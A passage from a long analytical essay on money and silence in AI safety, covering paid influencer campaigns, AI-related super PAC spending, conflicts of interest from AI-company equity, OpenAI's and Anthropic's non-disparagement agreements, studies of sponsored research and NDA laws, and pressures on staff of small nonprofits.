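Later reporting found a case closer to paying people for what they say. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, followed shared tracking links to at least two dozen AI-related campaigns that appeared to run through Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators per click or other action. Only three of the promoted articles were cautionary about AI.

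Most of the posts did not disclose a sponsor, but one identified Build American AI as its sponsor. That group is connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Urban Legend, which declined to comment, sometimes runs campaigns that contradict each other, which is hard to explain by conviction alone.

Build American AI has also sought creators through another agency. The newsletter Obsolete reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz received an offer and then exposed the campaign in *WIRED*. The agency's deals included $5,000 per TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. ControlAI also pays creators, so payment alone does not distinguish the two sides.

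Some people who accuse others of having hidden backers have backers themselves. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First, a group with prominent conservative signatories, of being a front for effective altruists. The article appears to be by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action. In *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, Hashim (2026) found a filing that lists two executives from Sacks's firm among that group's three directors. Sacks advises Donald Trump on AI. The accusation against Humans First may still be right, and it needs checking on its own evidence.

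In the 2026 US elections, critics of the AI industry outspent its supporters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums, at $72.3 million by 6 November. AI safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million of that, and the technology industry's right wing spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the last quarter before the vote, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Secrecy is also a problem on the safety side. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, for keeping its own operations opaque.

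### The charge that they are paid to reassure

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that safety groups serve their donors' financial interests by keeping public fear at a level Anthropic can tolerate. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and the company's founders and staff are about to become major donors. A law that stopped Anthropic from building larger models would cost these people money. The critics say this is why safety groups test models and propose voluntary standards but never call for a halt. Elmore makes a version of this accusation in complaining that Coefficient refuses to fund PauseAI US for Anthropic's sake.

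A donor who has pledged to give away his fortune can still have a conflict of interest over the shares he owns. A higher share price gives him more to donate, and if he believes that his grants save lives, he may care about that more than he would about having more to spend on himself.

The work that donors pay for is better evidence. Redwood Research investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The grant shows that Habryka was wrong to guess that Redwood could no longer get Coefficient's money, and that Coefficient will fund a group that scrutinises a leading AI company. But an equally thorough investigation of Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, would be a better test of whether the donors' shares matter.

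Both accusations can be true, even of the same organisation, because they concern different claims. A group may benefit when the public believes that AI is dangerous, and benefit again when the public believes that one company can be trusted with it. The two beliefs fit together well, since the more frightening the technology, the more it matters who builds it. The incentives vary with the kind of organisation:

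| Organisation | Reason to alarm | Reason to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Protest and campaign groups such as PauseAI US | Supporters give because they fear AI | Little, unless they seek money from AI company staff |
| Research groups funded by Coefficient | Donors may leave if the risk looks small | Some donors hold Anthropic shares, and its staff may give later |
| METR | Fear raises demand for evaluations | It needs companies' cooperation, though it refuses their money |
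| Grantees of the OpenAI Foundation | Donors may leave if the risk looks small | The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock |
| Safety teams inside companies | A larger risk justifies a larger team | Their salaries and shares depend on the company |

A critic who says both that evaluators exaggerate risks to raise money and that they play them down to protect share prices has to say in advance which accusation applies to which claim. Otherwise he can explain away alarming and reassuring reports alike, and nothing an evaluator publishes could count in its favour. Foundation for Freedom Online comes close to this when it complains in one paragraph that safety groups profit from fear and that investors in AI companies fund the people who assess them.

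### Capture that nobody planned

In March 2026 an effective altruist posted an essay that develops the worry about reassurance without accusing anyone of bad faith. The essayist uses the writer Scott Alexander's image of Moloch to describe bad outcomes that competition produces even though nobody chooses them, but admits that "regulatory capture" is often the better term. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was a priority, and some of them went to work at AI companies. A few of those companies became very valuable, which made their staff rich. Those staff are now preparing to donate through advisers and charities that the movement built, and the recipients include the organisations that evaluate their employer.

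Most of the essayist's argument is about selection. Someone who works at Anthropic will tend to see the value of evaluations that feed into its safety policy and of research that improves its models, and is less likely to fund a group that thinks Anthropic should stop. This can happen without anyone asking a grantee for a favour. The essayist also describes a slower influence inside the company, where an employee's idea of AI safety moves closer to her colleagues'. She experiences this change as learning, and some of it may be.

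The essayist counts an organisation as captured once its funding makes it less able to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if it has no such findings. This is a sensible worry about institutions, but it means a captured organisation and an independent one can publish identical work for years.

The essayist raises several objections to the argument. A community may just be funding what it believes in. Anthropic's employees hold varied views, and some might fund protest groups. Governments and older foundations could supply enough money to dilute Anthropic's, and grantmakers may already have conflict-of-interest rules that prevent the effect. A commenter added, and the essayist accepted, that Anthropic attracts and hires people who already believe in its approach, so much of the agreement among its staff may predate their employment.

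The essay ends with three predictions for the next five years, meaning by about March 2031:

- Money from Anthropic shares will become a dominant share of AI safety nonprofit funding, above 40%.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

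The essayist would admit being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

These three tests are less strict than they appear. Anthropic shares could supply 45% of the money and non-industry sources 55%, which would satisfy the funding condition on both sides. METR's growth is a poor measure because METR would refuse the money, so it could fall behind its rivals even if every founder of Anthropic wanted to fund it. The prediction about groups that favour binding limits is the most useful. Slow growth among those groups would support the selection claim, but it would not show that anyone had softened a view to win a grant.

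The essayist had no baseline figure, but the projections for 2026 allow a rough one. If Coefficient's $1 billion is 55% of the total, the field will receive about $1.8 billion this year. Suppose that money continues and gifts from Anthropic shares come on top of it:

- Gifts needed to reach 40%: $1.2 billion a year, because 1.2 ÷ (1.8 + 1.2) = 40%
- Share if the gifts come to $1 billion a year: 1 ÷ (1.8 + 1) = about 36%

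So the threshold could be reached, but this is far from certain. Anthropic's shares have only just begun to trade publicly, and no funder has published a breakdown of its donations by the source of the donors' wealth. Part of the $1.8 billion may already come from Anthropic shares, through Tallinn's giving or employees who use Longview. There is not yet enough evidence to judge the other two predictions.

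### What studies in other fields have isolated

The most careful attempt to separate influence from selection concerns charities that take corporate money. US agencies must publish proposed regulations and consider the public's comments on them, which leaves a record of who told the government what. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from the foundations of large companies. Their data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received such a grant and commented at least once.

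They then compared each pair of company and nonprofit across years. A drug company and a health charity may always care about the same rules, and the company may fund the charity for that reason. Because that shared interest is constant over time, it can't explain changes within a pair, so the comparison tests whether the two comment on the same rule more often just after a grant.

Nonprofits are more likely to comment on the same rule as a company that has recently given them a grant. In any given year, only 0.175% of all possible pairs of a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. A grant in the same year or the year before raised that chance by 76% relative to the average, or by 46% with controls for how active each company and nonprofit was that year. With those controls, grants made the year after a comment had no such association, which counts against a shared trend as the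 explanation.

The evidence that grants change what nonprofits say is weaker. After a grant, the nonprofit's comment became more similar to the company's by 6.1% of a standard deviation, a small change that was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The economists also scored how negative each comment was towards the rule, and found no sign that a grant moved the nonprofit's score closer to or further from the company's. They found a clearer link between grants and what regulators wrote. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. A company may therefore benefit from its grants even if they don't change what the nonprofit says.

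The study's design rules out lasting agreement between a company and a charity as the whole explanation. But a company might still fund a charity just when the two happen to agree about a coming rule. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation", as opposed to "comments-for-sale", and accept that their statistics cannot exclude it.

Their case studies lend some support to the harsher reading. Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several parts of the United States, but dropped the effort in 2010, the year after Coca-Cola and PepsiCo gave it more than $5 million. The timing is suspicious but doesn't show that the money caused the decision. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, recorded that Peabody Coal stopped funding its St Louis branch after the branch criticised fossil fuels to a regulator. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the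 company replied that it gave money only to its friends. Nobody has produced a comparable statement from Coefficient.

These findings apply more closely to some AI safety donors than to others. The companies studied had profits that depended on particular rules, and regulators often could not see their grants. Coefficient publishes its grants, and its founders' fortune does not depend on the wording of one AI regulation. Gifts from Anthropic's founders are more like the companies' grants, because a binding limit on powerful models could reduce the value of the shares that fund the gifts.

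Research and policy nonprofits also seemed less responsive to grants than other charities, though that result was marginal at best. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that only 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may have a political motive.

There is more evidence from medicine, but it is less useful for telling whether money changes opinions or goes to people who already hold them. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The papers compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. As an illustration, if 60 in 100 studies with other funding reported favourable results, about 76 in 100 sponsored studies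 would.

Selection could produce much of that gap, since a company tests the drugs it has most reason to expect will work. Selection explains less well why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did. The finding applies poorly to a donor like Moskovitz, because drug companies often design the trial and control the data, and Coefficient does not normally do either for its grantees. An AI company that publishes research on the safety of its own models is much more like the drug company.

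Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a far wider gap in 1998, when they examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking:

- Reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties: 29 of 31 (94%) concluded that it was not harmful
- Other reviews: 10 of 75 (13%) reached that conclusion

The gap persisted after accounting for the articles' quality, topic, year and whether they were peer reviewed. Review authors summarise others' published research, so the gap cannot come from their running different experiments.

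Selection can produce a figure like 94% without changing any scientist's mind. The tobacco companies' research council gave out more than $130 million, and lawyers often made its funding decisions. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that the council refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking dangerous. Coefficient's screening is much milder, since Muehlhauser says it funds people who doubt that AI poses any catastrophic risk. But even a mild preference makes agreement among grantees weaker evidence than it appears.

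Evidence from technology research is still patchy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical test when looking for benefits to users' well-being. A collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter test. The collaboration found a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who stayed off the platform, with a p-value of 0.015, but classed the drop as not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The correction is defensible, but the same result would have counted as an effect under the lenient test.

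Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Industry papers mentioned social impact at least as often as academic ones, which is mild evidence against the idea that company money keeps researchers from raising awkward subjects. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three of the 10,772 papers contained a conflict-of-interest statement. Medical researchers found the sponsorship gap by sorting studies by who paid for them, and few machine learning papers included the information needed to do that.

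## Exit agreements, confidentiality and equity at AI companies

A donor indirectly affects what a researcher says, through her organisation's budget. A contract with an AI company binds her personally and can still apply years later, when she works for a nonprofit that tests the company's models.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true, while a confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing information, including information that makes the company look good. Equity, meaning shares in the company, doesn't forbid any statements, but it gives employees who hold it a reason to avoid saying anything that might cost them money. The sentences in this table are invented and assume that the company's safety policy is public and its test results are not.

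| Restraint | Would stop or discourage | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement agreement | "Its safety policy is too weak" | "It published its safety policy in May" |
| Confidentiality agreement | "Its new model passed every safety test last week" | "Its safety policy is too weak" |
| Equity | "Governments should stop it from building larger models" | "Its rival's safety policy is too weak" |

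A single statement can be subject to all three restraints. If a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, a former employee who reveals this criticises the company, discloses confidential information and may lower the value of her own shares. Even if the company drops its ban on criticism, she can't mention the skipped test, because that information is still confidential.

The share price alone is usually a weak deterrent to criticising an employer. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, and her blog post wipes $100 million off its value. That is a fall of 0.01%, so she loses $500. If the company can cancel her shares, the same post could cost her all $5 million. A post that led to a law against larger models could also lower the share price enough to cost her a lot, but few posts have that effect.

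### The exit papers OpenAI used until 2024

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, she wrote that the agreement forbade criticism "for the rest of their lives". The documents contained these main terms:

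- A leaver could not make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone in a way calculated to harm its reputation.
- A leaver had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". Even admitting that it existed was a breach.
- A leaver who broke the agreement was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.
- A leaver who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose any vested equity, meaning shares that she had already earned.

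The last term was unusual. Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise not to criticise them, and anyone who prefers to speak can turn the money down. OpenAI instead threatened to take away shares that staff already owned, which had made up much of their pay and could be worth millions of dollars. An employment lawyer whom Piper consulted called the threat "egregious and unusual".

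OpenAI also gave people little time to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time. One man declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares but told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which shareholders in a private company can sell their shares. He would have kept his shares but might have had to wait years to sell them.

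Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the story appeared. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But his signature was on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company wide powers over former employees' shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

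According to Piper, most leavers gave in to OpenAI's threat to take their shares, so the company rarely had any reason to carry it out. Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's shares may well be true, but it is therefore weak evidence that the threat was harmless.

The following week, OpenAI told former employees in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company was releasing most past employees from the ban.

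OpenAI did not release people from mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Piper believed that these people included Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to start it. If she was right about Anthropic, the heads of one leading AI company could not freely criticise another, and outsiders could infer very little from their silence about OpenAI's safety record.

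OpenAI also kept control over who could sell shares in a tender offer. A spokesperson said former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. The spokesperson added that the company did not expect this to change, which is weaker than a promise never to exclude a critic.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

A few weeks later Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had done something similar. He said he knew from private information that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. He did not accuse Anthropic of threatening to take away vested shares.

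Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

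McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka objected that the ones he had seen clearly forbade people from mentioning them. A former employee who left in mid-2022 then confirmed that his agreement was "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms. He suggested that McCandlish might not have known this, and he did not think Anthropic had behaved especially badly. Anthropic released him from the whole agreement, including the parts unrelated to safety. It told everyone else that they could reveal their agreements, but said it would continue to honour mutual ones.

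Anthropic's practice was less coercive than OpenAI's because departing employees who refused to sign gave up a payment they had not yet earned, whereas at OpenAI they stood to lose years of past pay. A startup founder who joined the discussion said the severance templates he had been given by an investor and a law firm both contained the same two clauses. Another person who left Anthropic in 2023 said the company never offered him such an agreement.

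Both companies' agreements, however, could prevent a former employee from criticising the company and from explaining why they couldn't, which made silence similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic said nothing publicly when the OpenAI story broke, although it began changing its own exit agreements two weeks later. It explained itself only after Habryka's accusation.

There is less evidence about the terms that staff have signed more recently. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic committed not to let any non-disparagement clause stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. OpenAI promised the same year to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. These are the companies' own statements, and either company could change its papers or negotiate different terms with a senior leaver. The best sign that OpenAI's old threat to equity has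 gone is that Jacob Coxon publicly attacked the company in September 2026 while he still owned its shares.

### Trying to infer an agreement from silence

Former company staff do much of the external evaluation of AI companies. In 2024 they included the head of research at METR and senior staff at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. Their experience is useful because someone who has trained a large model knows where to look for problems. But an evaluator who has secretly promised not to criticise OpenAI has a conflict of interest that readers cannot take into account. One participant in the debate pointed out that it matters whether an evaluator merely owns OpenAI shares or has also accepted obligations in order to keep them.

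At the end of May 2024, a post on LessWrong proposed "non-disparagement canaries" as a way around the secrecy. The idea came from internet companies, some of which had published a notice saying they had never received a secret government demand for their customers' data. If they received one, they could not mention it, but they could take the notice down. Similarly, former OpenAI employees who were free to speak would say so, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable.

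The post's compilers listed more than 500 former employees who might have signed the agreement and found only five who had publicly reported being released from it. In an early version, the list included at least 12 people who worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations.

The list soon needed correcting. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had never signed the contract. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, had signed it but had recently been released. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had also signed, disputed the compilers' view that a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships covered anything that might make the company less valuable. He thought it only stopped people from stealing those relationships, and the compilers conceded that he might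 be right.

The method also depends on former employees saying publicly that they have been released, and most don't. Piper thought OpenAI had released nearly everyone. Around half a dozen former employees she had spoken to earlier all later told her they had been released, many others said the same, and nobody told her otherwise. Hilton suggested that so few had said so publicly because some were still deciding what to say, some wanted to avoid a controversy, and many had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway. One man who had worked there in 2017 noticed that his release lifted the restriction on criticism but not the one on confidentiality, so he asked for permission before mentioning the agreement at all.

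Suppose Piper was right, and 500 people were free but only five said so. Then 99% of free people stayed silent, and everyone still under the agreement would too. Silence is therefore almost no evidence that someone is still bound, because it is only about 1.01 times as likely from a bound person as from a free one.

Silence about whether someone is bound by an exit agreement is stronger evidence that they are when they have a strong reason to clear the matter up, as the head of an evaluator does. If half of the people in such jobs who are not bound would say so when asked, and everyone who is bound would stay silent, then silence is twice as likely from someone who is bound. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the person was bound should then raise it to about 33%.

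Barnes objected instead that the post focused on the wrong restraint. She wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had sold her OpenAI shares the year before to reduce any conflict with METR's work, and she had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. The agreement probably still had some effect on her, because she wanted companies to see her as someone who keeps her promises and can be trusted with confidential information.

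Barnes did think that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a small circle. She gave three larger reasons:

- Confidentiality agreements cover anything a person saw inside the company, so the ban on criticism matters only for criticism based on public information.
- Companies have informal ways to punish a critic. They can be less keen to collaborate with her, or make life harder for friends who still work there.
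- Many researchers want to be neutral experts and not campaigners.

Her last reason is a choice about how to work, and it can make an evaluator more trustworthy. The other two are restraints that OpenAI's reversal did not remove. In June 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They gave few details of those concerns, as one would expect if the letter was accurate, but this meant readers had no way to check.

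### What workers said once the law protected them

Barnes could describe her own reasons for keeping quiet, but people may misjudge such reasons. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, the economists Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) tested how these agreements affect workers in general by studying three US states that restricted them. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using the agreements to conceal unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment.

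The study used millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. The researchers compared the change in reviews after each law with the change over the same period in states without such a law. They then checked whether the difference was larger in industries where more workers had signed these agreements. In an earlier version of the paper, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) reported that coverage ranged from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If Californians had become more negative about their employers in 2019 for other reasons, reviews should have worsened in both industries. The researchers found a larger effect where more workers had signed the agreements, as should happen if the law weakened them.

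The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from Sojourner's employer, gives the latest estimates:

- The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, which would take a firm from 3.5 stars to 3.3.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The section of the review for a firm's drawbacks became about 8% longer, while the section for its good points did not change.
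- Advice to management rose by 6%.

Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title, according to the 2022 version. This fits much better with less fear of retaliation than with worse workplaces alone, because people who post negative reviews normally hide more about themselves.

This is clearer evidence of influence than anything in the debate over AI safety funding, since the laws did not change whom the firms had already hired. However, Sockin and colleagues attributed 20% to 30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to news coverage of non-disclosure agreements, which peaked around the time the laws passed. Some workers may have spoken up because of the publicity, without knowing that their legal position had changed.

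*Building Human Capital*, a study of workplace transparency, cites a 2025 finding by Cheng and colleagues that limits on non-disclosure agreements led to substantially more government safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

The percentages don't transfer to AI companies. The study grouped bans on criticism with bans on disclosure, because employers often put both in the same contract, so it can't show which kind kept people quiet. Glassdoor reviewers are also unnamed and among many employees, while only a few people lead a safety team at Anthropic, and their colleagues would recognise them at once even in an unsigned review.

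The laws also protected only people who reported unlawful conduct, and building a dangerous AI model is mostly legal. California's law had been in force for more than five years when Piper published her story, and it had not stopped OpenAI from using its exit papers. Later whistleblowing laws give AI company staff more protection.

### Staff who spoke anyway

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle human-level AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement even though he expected to lose his vested shares, which he estimated at about 85% or more of his family's net worth. OpenAI soon reversed course and let him keep them. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal everything he knew.

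Coxon had less at stake than Kokotajlo when he resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four months and that Anthropic's shares start to vest after six. He gave up shares he would have owned two months later, while Kokotajlo risked shares he already owned, so the interview's headline, that Coxon "gave up his equity", could mislead. Staying two more months could still have been very valuable to him, because Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

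He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, but he still held shares in its rival OpenAI. His thread accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. His OpenAI shares could lose value if warnings like his lead to strict regulation, or gain value if they persuade investors that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, so it isn't obvious whether the shares give him a financial reason to speak out or to stay quiet.

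Coxon's criticism was also general. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. An opinion of this kind breaks no confidentiality agreement. His case is good evidence that a former employee could publicly condemn both companies in 2026, but it does not show what would happen to someone who disclosed a particular failure. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he needed a good reference less than most people who resign.

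Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him while still employed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote that senior employees were generally the most concerned. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted both men within a day.

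Hubinger's statement is striking because he was describing his own team's work, and an employee who wanted to protect the company would be unlikely to volunteer that it had no plan. But he also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Anthropic's leaders had warned about extinction for years, so an employee who repeats the warning takes little risk with his boss. A harder test would be whether a serving employee could publicly accuse Amodei of a specific bad decision, against Amodei's wishes, and keep both his job and his unvested shares.

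A few outspoken employees can't show how free the others feel to speak. If three employees out of a thousand publicly call their company reckless, the other 997 may disagree, fear for their jobs or see no point in speaking up. Those who speak are also likely to be unusual. They may have more savings, stronger convictions or a more tolerant manager, and a company that tolerates criticism from its best-known safety researcher might treat a junior engineer differently.

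Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press so as to sound sensible, and express fear in private. VandeHei and Allen similarly reported that dozens of people they spoke to inside OpenAI and Anthropic had sounded "increasingly spooked" for months. So some staff apparently say more to colleagues and journalists than they publish under their own names. Their contracts may be the reason, but Coxon's account suggests a milder one: they want to sound reasonable, which a company can't change by rewriting its exit agreements.

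## Staff of small nonprofits and criticism of their own leaders

A researcher at a ten-person nonprofit may never criticise her director in public, even if she has signed nothing that forbids it. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two options for a member who believes an organisation is getting worse. The member can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Attachment to the organisation (loyalty) influences the choice.

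A complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could easily leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation stops hearing their complaints. Hirschman therefore expected loyalty to encourage members to speak up, since it keeps those who care most around long enough to argue.

Staff of small AI safety nonprofits have a lot to lose by leaving. Few employers do similar work and they know one another, so a critic's next employer may well ask the director she criticised for a reference. Her colleagues may also be her housemates and closest friends. The field has largely bypassed academic journals and built its own channels for sharing research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The people who read a complaint about a director are therefore often the people who will judge the critic's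 next paper or job application.

Accounts conflict on how closed this community is. One person described a team whose members spent most of their time together and looked down on outsiders. Someone who had been at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and had close ties to MIRI, replied that none of this matched their experience and that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger in those years.

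Concern for the cause can keep people quiet even if they have other jobs to go to. Many people know the case for AI risk through Eliezer Yudkowsky, so an attack on his judgement can sound like an attack on the idea that AI is dangerous. Hirschman also noticed that people who resign still suffer harms that fall on everybody. A parent who takes a child out of a failing state school still has to live in a town with a failing school. An employee who thinks MIRI's work affects whether humanity survives can't escape the effects of its decline by quitting. She may stay and argue, or she may say nothing because she thinks a scandal would damage the work. This motive can exist without any threat, and it is stronger the more sincerely she believes in the mission.

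### Secrets, public positions and leaders

An employer may ask staff to keep secrets, to avoid contradicting the organisation's public position, or to avoid criticising its leaders. There is often a good reason for secrecy. Nobody can take back a published method for making AI more powerful, and a company will stop sharing data with an evaluator that leaks it. But *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that many conversations become secret out of social inertia when nothing in them requires it.

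Expecting staff to keep to a public position can also be reasonable. If a nonprofit asks senators to vote for a bill and its own analyst posts the same week that the bill is useless, the senators' staff can't tell what the group wants. The nonprofit can fairly ask the analyst to make clear that she speaks only for herself.

Asking staff not to criticise leaders is harder to justify than asking them to keep information confidential or stay on message. A director deserves a fair hearing, and some disputes between colleagues should stay private. But donors and job applicants rely on the director's judgement, so they need to know about staff concerns with it, and the director who asks for silence is often the person it protects. A director who wants to avoid criticism can also make the request seem more reasonable by calling the criticism confidential or off-message.

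Public positions cause the most trouble in organisations that both campaign and do research. In 2021 a LessWrong commenter illustrated this with an imaginary libertarian group whose leader tweets that anyone who understood the harm done by taxes would never stop screaming. The group hires honest economists, who notice signs that taxes sometimes help the economy. The commenter suspected that they would hesitate to ask their boss to let them investigate. The commenter added that campaigners want a problem to look hard so that people take it seriously, while researchers want to make it easy.

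The commenter was writing about MIRI. Someone replied that MIRI was a research organisation that had said almost nothing in public for four years, and that Yudkowsky's personal Twitter account did not make it an advocacy group. That was a fair answer in 2021, but MIRI is now mainly an advocacy organisation, so the analogy fits much better. It is still only an analogy, because the commenter did not identify any MIRI researcher who had suppressed a reassuring result.

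Staff can label their views as their own rather than their employer's. For example, the head of a MIRI research team once began a comment by saying that it was written in a personal capacity. The comment pointed out that competition law might hinder AI companies from agreeing to restrain development, which is awkward for people who want such agreements. A label like this stops readers from quoting the comment as MIRI's position. It gives much less protection to employees who want to criticise their own director, because the director can still read the criticism.

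### Letting a communications team see the draft

Many organisations have a communications team that reads what staff write before they publish it. The team looks for confidential information, factual mistakes and sentences that a journalist could quote out of context. Sometimes the team only wants to know what is coming, sometimes it suggests changes that the writer can ignore, and sometimes the writer can't publish without its approval.

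Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who led a research team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on 3 November 2025. He wrote that he had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations but was speaking only for himself (Carlsmith, 2025). He did not say whether either organisation had asked for changes.

The published post still contained plenty of criticism. Carlsmith wrote that he was less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic was good for the world. He was more worried about AI systems escaping human control than he thought the typical person at Anthropic was, and he might have pushed harder for regulation. He was vaguer about the employer he was leaving, writing that "Open Phil has many flaws" but naming none and going on to praise it warmly. This may just be good manners in a farewell post, but a reader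 can't tell whether he wanted to list the flaws. Draft review makes this harder to judge, because a writer who knows who will read the draft can leave things out before sending it.

Carlsmith had also negotiated what he could publish after joining Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, including work on the document that sets out how its AI, Claude, should behave. He can publish anything else, including criticism of the AI industry, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still planned to keep the communications team informally updated. Carlsmith acknowledged that social pressure could still restrict or distort what he said. He would see being unable to write as he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

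That is a believable threat to quit, and he agreed his terms before he started, when Anthropic still had to persuade him to come. A well-known writer with savings can negotiate this way, but a 24-year-old applying for her first research job probably can't, and she may not think to ask.

### MIRI's secrecy and the people it affected

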